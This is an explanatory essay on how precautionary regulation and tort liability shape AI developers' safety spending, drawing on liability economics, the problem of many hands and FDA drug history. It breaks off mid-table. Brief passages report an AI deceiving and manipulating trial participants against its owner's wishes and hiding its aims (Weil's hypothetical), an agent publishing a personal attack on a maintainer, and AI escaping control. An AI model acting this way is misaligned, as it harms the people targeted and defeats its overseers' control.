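# Precautionary and reactive governance of high-risk AI: how incentives shape what organisations spend on safety

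## What precautionary and reactive governance are, and why companies pay for safety

Governments control dangerous activities in two broad ways. Precautionary governance requires evidence of acceptable risk before an activity starts or a product goes on sale. Reactive governance lets the activity go ahead and responds after a harm or a violation, through lawsuits, fines, recalls or new law. The driving test is precautionary, since a learner may not drive alone until an examiner has watched them drive safely. Claims for damages after a collision are reactive, since a licensed driver needs no approval for each trip but has to pay for the injury if they carelessly hit someone.

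Most risky activities, including driving, fall under both kinds of rule at once. For companies that build the most capable AI systems, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish rules that prescribe safety practices in advance, penalties for breaking those rules, and damages that courts award once someone suffers harm. Tort law is the civil law under which victims sue for such damages. A court will often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness, but complying with the statute does not usually protect a company from a lawsuit. The two approaches differ in timing and in who bears the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence. The company has to show that its product is safe enough before releasing it, whereas after an accident the victim generally has to show that the company caused the harm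 and, in many cases, that it was at fault.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known statement of the case for acting early comes from environmental law, where it has a weak version and a strong one. Governments adopted the weak version at a United Nations conference in 1992, as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, a state facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is weak because it covers only such threats and measures, and rules out only one reason for delay. A government could accept it and still leave a given risk to the courts for another reason.

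The strong version dates from 1998, when a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Their *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if some of the causal links are unproven, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It drops the earlier requirements that the threat be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective.

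The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that the strong version, taken literally, forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may leave people breathing smoke from coal plants, and a longer drug trial may mean that some patients die waiting for the drug. If any threat of harm is enough to trigger precaution, a regulator violates the principle whether it blocks an activity or allows it. The Wingspread participants partly anticipated this objection by asking decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including no action, but they gave no method for choosing when every alternative carries some danger.

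A common reply limits the precautionary principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm, and Sunstein came to accept a restricted version like this. Regulators then weigh costs and benefits for ordinary risks, and the burden of proof is reversed only where compensation could not make up for the harm. The reply is most convincing when only one option carries a catastrophic risk. If delay might also end in catastrophe, regulators still have to compare the two risks. Even so, the restricted version lets a legislature require proof of safety before release for a few activities without holding that all activities need it.

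### What a company expects to pay

Whichever approach the law takes, the company makes most of the decisions about precautions. Safety investment here means the money, staff, computing power and time that go into finding and reducing risk, including the cost of delay. Some of this spending pays for itself. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that where customers bear the risk and can see how dangerous each firm's product is, competition alone produces the right amount of care. Buyers count the expected accident loss as part of the price, so a firm that takes too little care loses customers. If buyers know only the average risk across the industry, a firm that spent more on care could not charge more for it, so without liability no firm in the model spends anything. Competition also does not protect strangers, who suffer from the product without buying it. Harm to them is an externality,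 meaning that it falls on people other than those who decide to take the risk.

Liability is a way to return that cost to the decision-maker. Let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm if the accident happens. More spending lowers p(x), though each further dollar lowers it by less. The expected cost to society as a whole is

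x + p(x) × h

and the best level of care, which economists write x*, makes this sum as small as possible. At x* the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The company, for its part, minimises

x + p(x) × (what it expects to pay after an accident).

A company that expects to pay for the full harm, h, will choose the level of care x* out of self-interest, but companies often expect to pay less. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) writes the expected payment as q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that a victim sues and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets, y. A company that could pay for a harm of $100 million but has a 50% chance of being sued will take the care appropriate to a harm of $50 million.

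The formula leaves out reputation, which may matter a good deal. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies in which the reputational damage from litigation deterred companies more than the money they stood to lose in court. A company's calculation should therefore include the loss of customers and investors, although that loss is also limited, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

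### Strict liability and negligence

Courts have two basic rules for deciding when an injurer pays for the harm it causes. Under strict liability it pays even if it took reasonable care, while under negligence it pays only if it did not. Negligence is the usual rule in American law, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

In the simplest model, strict liability and negligence both lead a company to spend x* on care. Under strict liability, the company pays for its care and the full expected harm, so it minimises the same sum as society. Under negligence, it owes no damages if it spends x*, but if it spends less, it must also pay the expected damages. Spending less always costs more in total, because the sum of care and expected harm is never below x* + p(x*)h, which is more than x* alone.

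Under strict liability a court has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also work out how much care would have been reasonable and how much the company took. Any precaution the court cannot observe is left out of the negligence standard. Shavell points out that the choice of rule also affects how much of the risky activity takes place. Under negligence, a careful company pays only for its precautions and victims bear the remaining expected harm, p(x*)h, so the company engages in the activity too often. Under strict liability, the company pays for that remaining harm as well.

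Scholars disagree about how much this weakness matters for AI. Ramakrishnan describes and rejects the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's argument that negligence does not cover harm from model behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court could not identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania judgment under which a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. This seems to be an accurate account of the case law, but the approach would leave juries to weigh the entire social value of a release. Shavell suggests that courts usually focus on care because that kind of judgment is difficult. Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence because a developer receives only part of the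 benefit that its model brings to other people, so making it pay for all of the harm could stop releases that do more good than harm.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause losses in the billions, but the utility can lose at most $100 million. So it may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

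Insurance alone does not close the gap. An injurer with $30,000 who buys full cover against a liability of $100,000 spends 70% of the premium covering losses the victim would otherwise have borne, and in Shavell's model an injurer who is indifferent to risk buys no cover. Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can observe a company's precautions and adjust the premium accordingly. If they cannot, the company has even less reason to take care than it had without insurance.

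Ramakrishnan illustrates the size of the problem with an AI developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a catastrophe doing $200 billion of damage. With no safety regime, the risk of the catastrophe is 2%. A basic regime costing $10 million cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced regime costing $50 million cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive regime costing $200 million cuts it to 0.1%. The totals in the table and the calculations after it apply the two formulas above to these figures, and are not Ramakrishnan's. They assume strict liability, that a lawsuit is certain, and that damages are capped at $5 billion.

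| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Company's expected total | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

The company picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Liability has some effect, because without it the company would have no financial reason to spend even $10 million. But liability isn't enough to make the company move from the basic to the advanced regime, which would cost an extra $40 million and save it only $25 million in expected damages, even though the move would prevent $1,000 million of expected harm.

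Strict liability would work even if the company had much less than $200 billion. With assets above $8 billion it would choose the advanced regime, and above $37.5 billion the comprehensive one. The incentive weakens if a lawsuit is less certain. If the chance of a suit fell below one in five, even the basic regime would not be worth paying for to a company with $5 billion.

Very rich companies face the same problem at a larger scale. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Either accident would bankrupt the developer, so under strict liability it has no financial reason to give up the extra profit.

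### Why negligence may do better near insolvency

Sufficient care removes a company's liability under negligence, but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. Shavell proved that this difference changes how a company's care depends on its assets. Under strict liability, a company with very few assets takes no care, and care rises gradually with assets. Under negligence, care follows the same pattern when assets are low, but jumps to the efficient level while assets are still smaller than the harm the company might cause.

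The jump appears in the example if a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care. The developer can then spend $50 million on the advanced regime and owe nothing, or buy the basic regime and face an expected total cost of $60 million. It chooses the advanced regime, and would do so with any assets above $4 billion, half the threshold under strict liability.

However, the developer can always ignore the court's standard at an expected cost of $60 million, so it will not meet a standard that costs more than that. If reasonable care means the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the developer will buy the basic regime and risk losing in court. Complying would be cheaper only if the developer had more than $30 billion in assets. Ramakrishnan suggests that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive regimes, and that the strength of this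 incentive depends on how closely the developer expects the court's view of reasonable care to follow the reduction in risk. On these figures the incentive is sufficient only for the advanced regime, and even then the developer must be fairly confident of winning. If it is sure to lose with the basic regime, it will pay for the advanced regime only if it puts the chance of losing with the advanced regime below 40%.

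Theorists disagree about whether negligence leads to more care than strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, analyse more realistic extensions of the standard model and find that negligence may lead to less. In this example, a lenient court is enough to produce that result. If the court accepts the advanced regime as reasonable care, a developer with $40 billion will stop there, whereas under strict liability it would have adopted the comprehensive one.

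Ramakrishnan also argues that, under negligence, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards offer some protection against ruin. Under strict liability, the lawyers can no longer say this, and businesspeople and programmers make more of the decisions. Early lawsuits over chatbots support the idea that the parties will dispute how much care the company took. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI has replied that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. A record of testing can therefore help a company defend itself, but it can also give the plaintiff evidence, so companies have a reason not to investigate risks too closely.

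### When liability is not enough

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) sets out four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

If companies know more than the regulator about the dangers of an activity and the cost of precautions, letting them decide what to do and making them pay for the harm they cause is better than regulation. A regulator who cannot tell one company's circumstances from another's has to set a single standard for all of them. In Shavell's formal model, the best such standard suits the company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation is better where the state has expertise or data that companies lack.

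The case for regulation is stronger when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, because a mandatory precaution binds the company whatever its assets. The case is also stronger when victims are unlikely to sue. Sarel explains in *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023) that victims may not sue if the harm is spread so widely that none of them has enough at stake, if it takes so long to appear that the evidence decays, or if they cannot tell who caused it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

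Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts deal only with cases in which harm has occurred, while inspectors must also check companies that will never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) found that negligence liability keeps this advantage even when regulation sets the same standard of behaviour. The saving is greatest when accidents are rare. This is a problem for controlling catastrophes, which are rare but also so large that companies are least able to pay for the harm.

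Shavell thought existing practice was broadly sensible by these criteria. It left ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulated serious hazards to health or the environment directly. For AI, the criteria favour different approaches for different harms. Sarel applied them to chatbot errors, such as inaccurate output that a lawyer relies on, and concluded that knowledge, ability to pay and administrative cost tended to favour liability, while only the difficulty of suing favoured regulation. That conclusion is reasonable for a botched legal brief, but for a $200 billion catastrophe, ability to pay favours regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who also considered such large harms, would probably choose regulation if they could have only one of the two.

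Legislatures can combine regulation with liability, and Shavell's model generally favours doing so. Companies must meet a standard before engaging in the activity, and they remain liable for harm. The standard can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous companies above it. But if every company can pay in full and is certain to be sued, liability alone gives the ideal result. And if assets or the chance of a suit are low enough, no company does more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing. The developer with $5 billion is close to this second situation. Strict liability leads it to spend only $10 million on safety, so if a standard required either of the more expensive regimes, the spending above $10 million would be due to the standard alone.

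## How shared responsibility weakens precaution and disclosure

A company that acts alone and expects to pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to prevent it. But several companies often share a dangerous project, as on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, and each may then do less to reduce the risk than a single owner would. A company that will bear a quarter of a loss gains only a quarter of the benefit of preventing it. After an accident, victims may also be unable to tell which company should have acted. And because a plaintiff can use evidence of danger against the company that collected it, a company may avoid looking for such evidence.

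### Paying for a share of the loss

Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and reduces expected harm by $5 million. A company liable for all of the harm will buy it and come out $3 million ahead. Now suppose four companies run a project together, and each can buy such a precaution for its own part of the work. If they split every loss equally, a company that buys its precaution saves itself only $1.25 million, while the other three share the remaining $3.75 million of the benefit. That saving is less than the $2 million price, so none of them buys. Each then bears $5 million in expected losses that would have been prevented if all four had spent $2 million each.

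Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) deals with partners who share the proceeds of joint work. A partner who receives a share s of the team's output will stop working when they value another hour of their time at more than s times what the hour would add. The team does best if everyone works until they value another hour at the full amount it would add, which would require every partner's share to be 1. But the partners' shares add up to 1, so at least some of them work too little.

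The four companies could each sign a contract promising to buy their precaution, which would work if they could check on one another. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's proof, describes a team whose members can observe the total output but not each other's effort. Companies that work together can usually see each other's equipment but may find it much harder to judge how carefully a partner has tested something.

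Holmström's solution is to bring in an outsider, so that the members' rewards and penalties no longer have to add up to what the team produces. Social Science Space gives the example of a venture capitalist who sets a team's rewards and penalties and keeps whatever is left. If output falls even slightly short, every member loses a large payment, so nobody shirks. But VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that such a harsh penalty does not work when the link between effort and results is uncertain. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, also showed that it generally fails to produce ideal effort if the members dislike risk. Both limits are serious for safety, since careful companies sometimes have accidents and careless ones often avoid them.

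### Making each careless company liable for everything

Many courts already use a rule that can restore the incentive. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the responsible parties. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, argued that negligence rules of this kind lead every party to take the right amount of care. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, proved this for two parties, and the same reasoning applies to the four companies. If three of them have taken care, the fourth would owe the whole $5 million, so it spends the $2 million on precautions. Several companies will not stay careless together either. Two careless companies, for example, would owe $10 million between them. At least one would owe $5 million or more, however the court divided the damages, and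 would save money by taking precautions.

In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) compare this rule with non-joint liability, under which a careless company pays only its own share and the victim cannot recover the rest from companies that took care. The table applies the rules to the example, assuming the other three companies take care and everyone can pay.

| Rule | What a company saves by spending $2m | Does it buy the precaution? |
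|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, loss split equally | $1.25m | No |
| Negligence, each careless company pays only its own quarter | $1.25m | No |
| Negligence, careless companies pay the whole loss | $5m | Yes |

Joint liability does not help under strict liability, because a careful company still has to pay its share. Kornhauser and Revesz imagine two firms that dump waste at the same landfill and pay in proportion to the amount they dumped, while the damage grows faster than the amount of waste. Suppose the damage in millions of dollars is the square of the number of loads. If each firm dumps one load, the damage is $4 million and each pays $2 million. If one firm adds a second load, the damage rises to $9 million and that firm pays two-thirds, or $6 million. Its bill rises by $4 million while the damage rises by $5 million, so the other firm pays the remaining $1 million. A rule that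 charged each firm for all of the extra damage it caused would remove this problem, but the firms would then pay more in total than the victims had lost.

Joint liability can also weaken the incentive to take care when one of the companies is judgment-proof. Suppose that two companies cause a $100 million accident, and that one has no assets and the other has $60 million. The second company owes the full $100 million and loses everything. If it had taken enough care to reduce the harm to $80 million, it would still have lost everything, so it has no reason to take that care. If it were liable only for its own half, the same care would have cut its bill from $50 million to $40 million. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, since one company's insolvency leads the other to behave as if it were insolvent too. But neither rule is better in every case. If the second company had $200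 million in assets, joint liability would give it more reason to take care, because the care would save it $20 million instead of $10 million.

The proof also assumes that courts know as much about each party's care as the parties do. Golding shows that if the parties know more, how the court divides the damages matters, and letting a company that has paid recover part of the money from the others can then improve care. Courts divide damages in many different ways. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, found several of the common-law rules inefficient, at a time when some American states were trying to limit joint liability.

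### The problem of many hands

Joint liability is useful only if a victim can show that somebody was careless. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described a "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected both automatically blaming the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the matter, and blaming the whole group equally. He preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed, while allowing excuses such as ignorance and compulsion.

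When nobody can tell who was at fault, every company involved may expect to pay nothing, whereas the four companies sharing a loss in the example know exactly what each will pay.

Psychologists also claim that people feel less responsible when others could act in their place. In the classic experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané put New York University students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. Each student heard what sounded like another participant having a seizure, but the other voices were recordings. Of the 13 students who thought that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% of the 26 who thought that one other student was listening, and to 31% of the 13 who thought that four others were. The average delay rose from 52 seconds in the first group to 166 seconds in the last.

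These were small groups, but later research supports the basic finding. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others made people less likely to help, though the effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found more encouraging results in security camera footage of 219 real public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and somebody was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

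The experiment and the footage are compatible, because each person may be less likely to help while the group as a whole is not. If the students' decisions were independent, Darley and Latané's percentages would give a victim an 85% chance of help with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra listeners almost exactly offset the drop in each person's likelihood of helping. That is reassuring when only one person needs to act, such as by reporting a crack in a pipe, but much less so when every party has to do its own part. If five companies each independently had a 31% chance of checking their own component, the chance that all five would do so would be less than 1%.

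The evidence on bystanders applies only partly to companies. The students were strangers with no assigned duties and a few seconds to decide, whereas a company can take months, hire lawyers and write down who is responsible for what. The comparison is closer for employees who all know about the same problem. Hussain, Shu, Tangirala and colleagues (2019), in *The Voice Bystander Effect*, found that employees were less likely to raise a problem with their managers if they thought their colleagues also knew about it. This suggests that a company should name the person who has to report a hazard, but it does not show that companies themselves behave like the students. When companies leave a precaution to someone else, their reasons are more likely to be financial.

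### Why it can pay not to look

A company with no partners may still avoid learning about a danger. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed American liability law. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to produce research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do this research, but finding a hazard would give victims the evidence they lack. If it does no research, it can generally avoid liability, because neither victims nor government programmes are likely to do the work instead. Even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect it in court.

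Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others, which nobody will do. Basic safety tests are affordable, but courts put the burden of proof on the victim in both situations.

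A company might skip an affordable test if victims would struggle to prove what made them ill. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of containing a hidden hazard that would cause $100 million of harm. A test costs $1 million, and removing the hazard would cost $20 million. Without the test, victims have only a 5% chance of proving that the product made them ill, so the company's expected liability is $0.5 million. With the test, the company spends $1 million and has a 10% chance of spending $20 million more, for an expected total of $3 million. It therefore prefers not to know, even though testing would prevent $10 million of expected harm. If courts presumed that an untested product had caused the illness, the company would expect to pay $10 million without the test and would run it.

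This reasoning does not apply to every harm. Wagner notes that causation is easier to prove when an injury appears immediately, or when a disease is so rare that doctors can trace it to one substance. The lack of testing also does not prove that liability law caused it, because markets and regulators had failed to produce the research too. Wagner's later *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) proposes liability rules that would require companies to disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know.

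Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be especially bad in AI. Test results can help a plaintiff prove that a model caused the harm. They can also show that the developer knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages, extra money a court awards to punish serious wrongdoing. Makers of cars and chemicals are also tempted not to look for risks, but regulators can demand tests or disclosure from them. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI development, although society relies on developers to discover poorly understood risks, such as AI systems escaping human control. The incentives may become worse after a disaster. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may gamble on new and riskier products before the court rules, since it has little left to lose.

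This argument is about incentives, but Ramakrishnan cautions against assuming that AI companies act only out of narrow self-interest. Disclosure can also help a company in court. OpenAI's answer to the Raine lawsuit, for example, cited a safety scorecard the company had published. Developers therefore have a reason to test and publish when they expect good results, and to avoid both when they expect bad ones.

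### Would strict liability help?

Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence covers harm that nobody yet knows how to prevent. He wants courts to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares this development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. A strictly liable developer that had run all the standard tests but still doubted its safeguards would have a financial reason to delay release until it had better ones.

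Weil also thinks that victims will have trouble proving causation under negligence. If a developer carelessly skipped a test, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury, which may be difficult when nobody can trace what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan, who thinks a release can itself be careless, replies that courts often relax this requirement. For example, when a manufacturer has failed to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the victim would have followed a warning. They made similar allowances for people with cancers caused by asbestos. Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide, without more evidence of what the developer did wrong.

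Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would at most partly reduce the legal risk that testing creates for a developer. Because fault does not matter under strict liability, an internal memo showing that the developer knew about a risk should do less damage in court. But evidence of wrongdoing would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging, since the developer can no longer defend itself by showing that it took care.

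Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it does, anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. If it only offers access over the internet, it can log each use. After a cyberattack, victims would find it harder to prove that the attacker had used a published model, so the threat of liability may encourage the developer to publish the weights, even though this is riskier. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh this advantage against the chance that a court will find the release careless, but this deterrent is absent under strict liability, which applies whether or not the developer was careless.

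Negligence suits can also reveal information, because plaintiffs need to find out how a company made its decisions. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls. Under strict liability, plaintiffs have less reason to investigate those decisions, although the prospect of punitive damages gives them some.

The better rule for disclosure probably depends on how easy the harm is to trace. If a chat log already connects an injury to one model, the developer gains little from avoiding evidence of causation, and strict liability would make keeping internal records less risky. Ramakrishnan's objection is much stronger when the harm is hard to trace, as with an attack using downloaded weights.

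Weil has a separate proposal for disasters so large that no developer could pay for them. If a smaller accident shows that an AI system could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts would award punitive damages for that larger risk. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and manipulates people into taking part, against its owner's wishes, and some suffer terrible side effects. A more capable system might have hidden its aims until it could do far more damage.

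The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most that a company could insure. If a developer could pay at most $5 billion, covering a $200 billion catastrophe would take at least 40 near misses. Weil accepts that if such warnings are unlikely, governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as they do with medicines. Another difficulty follows from Wagner's argument. A developer that might owe billions for a near miss has a strong incentive not to investigate strange behaviour in its systems or tell anyone about it.

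### Who is responsible along the AI supply chain

An AI product may involve the developer that trained the model, the cloud company that supplies computing power, the firm that builds an application, the organisation that deploys it and the person who uses it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the law on the foreign developer's responsibility is unsettled.

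Each party in such a chain could reduce the risk. The developer could test the model on medical questions, the application builder could test it in the local language, and a clinic that deploys the chatbot could have a nurse check its answers. If they expect to share the damages, each has too little reason to pay for its own check. Each can also argue that another was better placed to catch the mistake. The builder may prefer to rely on the developer's general assurances, because running its own tests could leave it with a record of errors that it failed to fix.

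Joint liability could help if the developer were both careless and within reach of the court. It would then matter less if a local builder had few assets, because a rich developer would have to cover the whole loss. Victims would also be more likely to be paid. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a victim with a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants and an independent 50% chance of winning against each. The victim can expect to recover $75 under joint liability, but $50 if each defendant pays only its half.

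Cloud companies may have more influence than their place in the chain suggests. In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, First County Bank alleges that Microsoft approved the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o model through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short. If this is true, Microsoft was a second reviewer that could have stopped the release. A second review doesn't make a release safer if either reviewer assumes the other has done the work.

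Interviews suggest that people who build AI often see safety as someone else's job. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think it was their job, or in their power, to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines. They tended to leave these questions to people earlier or later in the chain. Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* and found that organisations commonly acted only under outside pressure, such as from the press or regulators.

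In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and social experts to identify the conditions under which nobody can be held to account for an AI system. They sorted these conditions into nine categories. Some concern institutions, including networks with too many actors, actors who cannot be penalised, and rules that are unclear or unknown to the people they cover. Others arise from the technology, because AI systems are opaque, have no moral capacities and change faster than people can oversee them. The rest concern attitudes and incentives, as when companies shift blame, describe AI as impossible to govern or put profit first.

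The categories also reinforce each other. A longer chain makes it harder to trace a mistake and gives each company more partners to blame. One engineer compared AI developers to an aircraft maker that blames its supplier, and imagined them saying, "I am just using someone else's component." The interviews also revealed that many practitioners did not know about the professional standards for their work, a problem that none of the 15 papers had discussed.

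Nguyen and colleagues then applied their framework to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and detected 17 of the framework's 20 more detailed conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent used a human-looking identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The software's licence disclaimed liability for everyone in the chain.

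The framework is a useful list of things to check, but it doesn't measure how often these conditions occur or how they affect spending on safety. Nguyen and colleagues' central claim is that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, unless the arrangement changes. But a legislature can often change the arrangement, for example by requiring people who run agents to identify themselves and making them liable for harm the agents cause. A computer science professor in the interviews made a similar point by saying that if a dog bites you, you sue its owner.

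### How much control frontier developers have

Responsibility for the most capable models may be more concentrated than the long supply chain suggests. A handful of companies train them, and Ramakrishnan argues that these companies also hold an extraordinary share of the expertise needed to understand the risks. The developer chooses the training methods, runs the main safety tests and decides when to release the model. A clinic that uses a chatbot can check some of its answers, but it cannot retrain the model or find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nguyen and colleagues add that dominant developers can set the terms on which other companies use their models.

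Sometimes one company fills almost every role in the chain. In the Raine case, OpenAI trained the model, built the chatbot and offered it directly to the public. When a developer uses a model only inside the company, there may be no outside builder or customer to share the blame. In these cases, a rule that puts the main duty on the developer would avoid most of the problem of many hands. The medical chatbot and OpenClaw are different because other people can change an open model or give an agent new powers after the original developer has lost control.

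However, concentrating responsibility in one company does not solve the disclosure problem. The developer that knows most about a model also has the most to lose from evidence that the model is dangerous, and outsiders may struggle to uncover what it does not disclose. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the frontier developers founded many of the leading independent testing organisations and make up much of their staff. He also notes that these organisations rely on the developers to give them access to the models voluntarily.

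## Medicines: proof before sale

Until 1938, American drug law was mainly reactive. The government could punish a company for mislabelling a medicine, but nobody had to show that it was safe before selling it. Congress introduced that requirement after one disaster and strengthened it after another. A company now has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

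### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early treatment for bacterial infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity before sending out 633 shipments. The medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents*. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

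Selling an untested drug was legal at the time. The FDA could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which made the label false. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. Patients had drunk the rest. The owner of Massengill, the company that made the drug, said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." The company paid a fine of about $26,000, or roughly $250 for each death.

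President Roosevelt signed a new drug bill in June 1938, after it had been stuck in Congress for five years. The law required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a drug was safe, as Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). But if the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Companies could also give unapproved drugs to doctors to test on patients, with almost no supervision.

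Thalidomide showed the danger of that exemption. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because the company had not tested it adequately. Even so, doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and given them to about 20,000 Americans. Seidman reports that ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

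Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was safe and, using well-controlled trials, that it worked. Before testing it on people, they needed the FDA's permission and, generally, those people's consent. The amendments also ended automatic approval, so when the FDA was slow to decide, a drug now had to wait instead of going on sale. The manufacturer Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and more than 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

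### Who produces the evidence and who can stop the drug

The company developing a drug pays for its studies, and either runs them or hires others to do so. The FDA does not test drugs itself. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors, explains that the agency examines the results of the studies and weighs the drug's benefits against its risks.

| Step | What the company does and pays for | Who can stop the drug |
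|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Looks for signs of harm and plans the human trials | The company |
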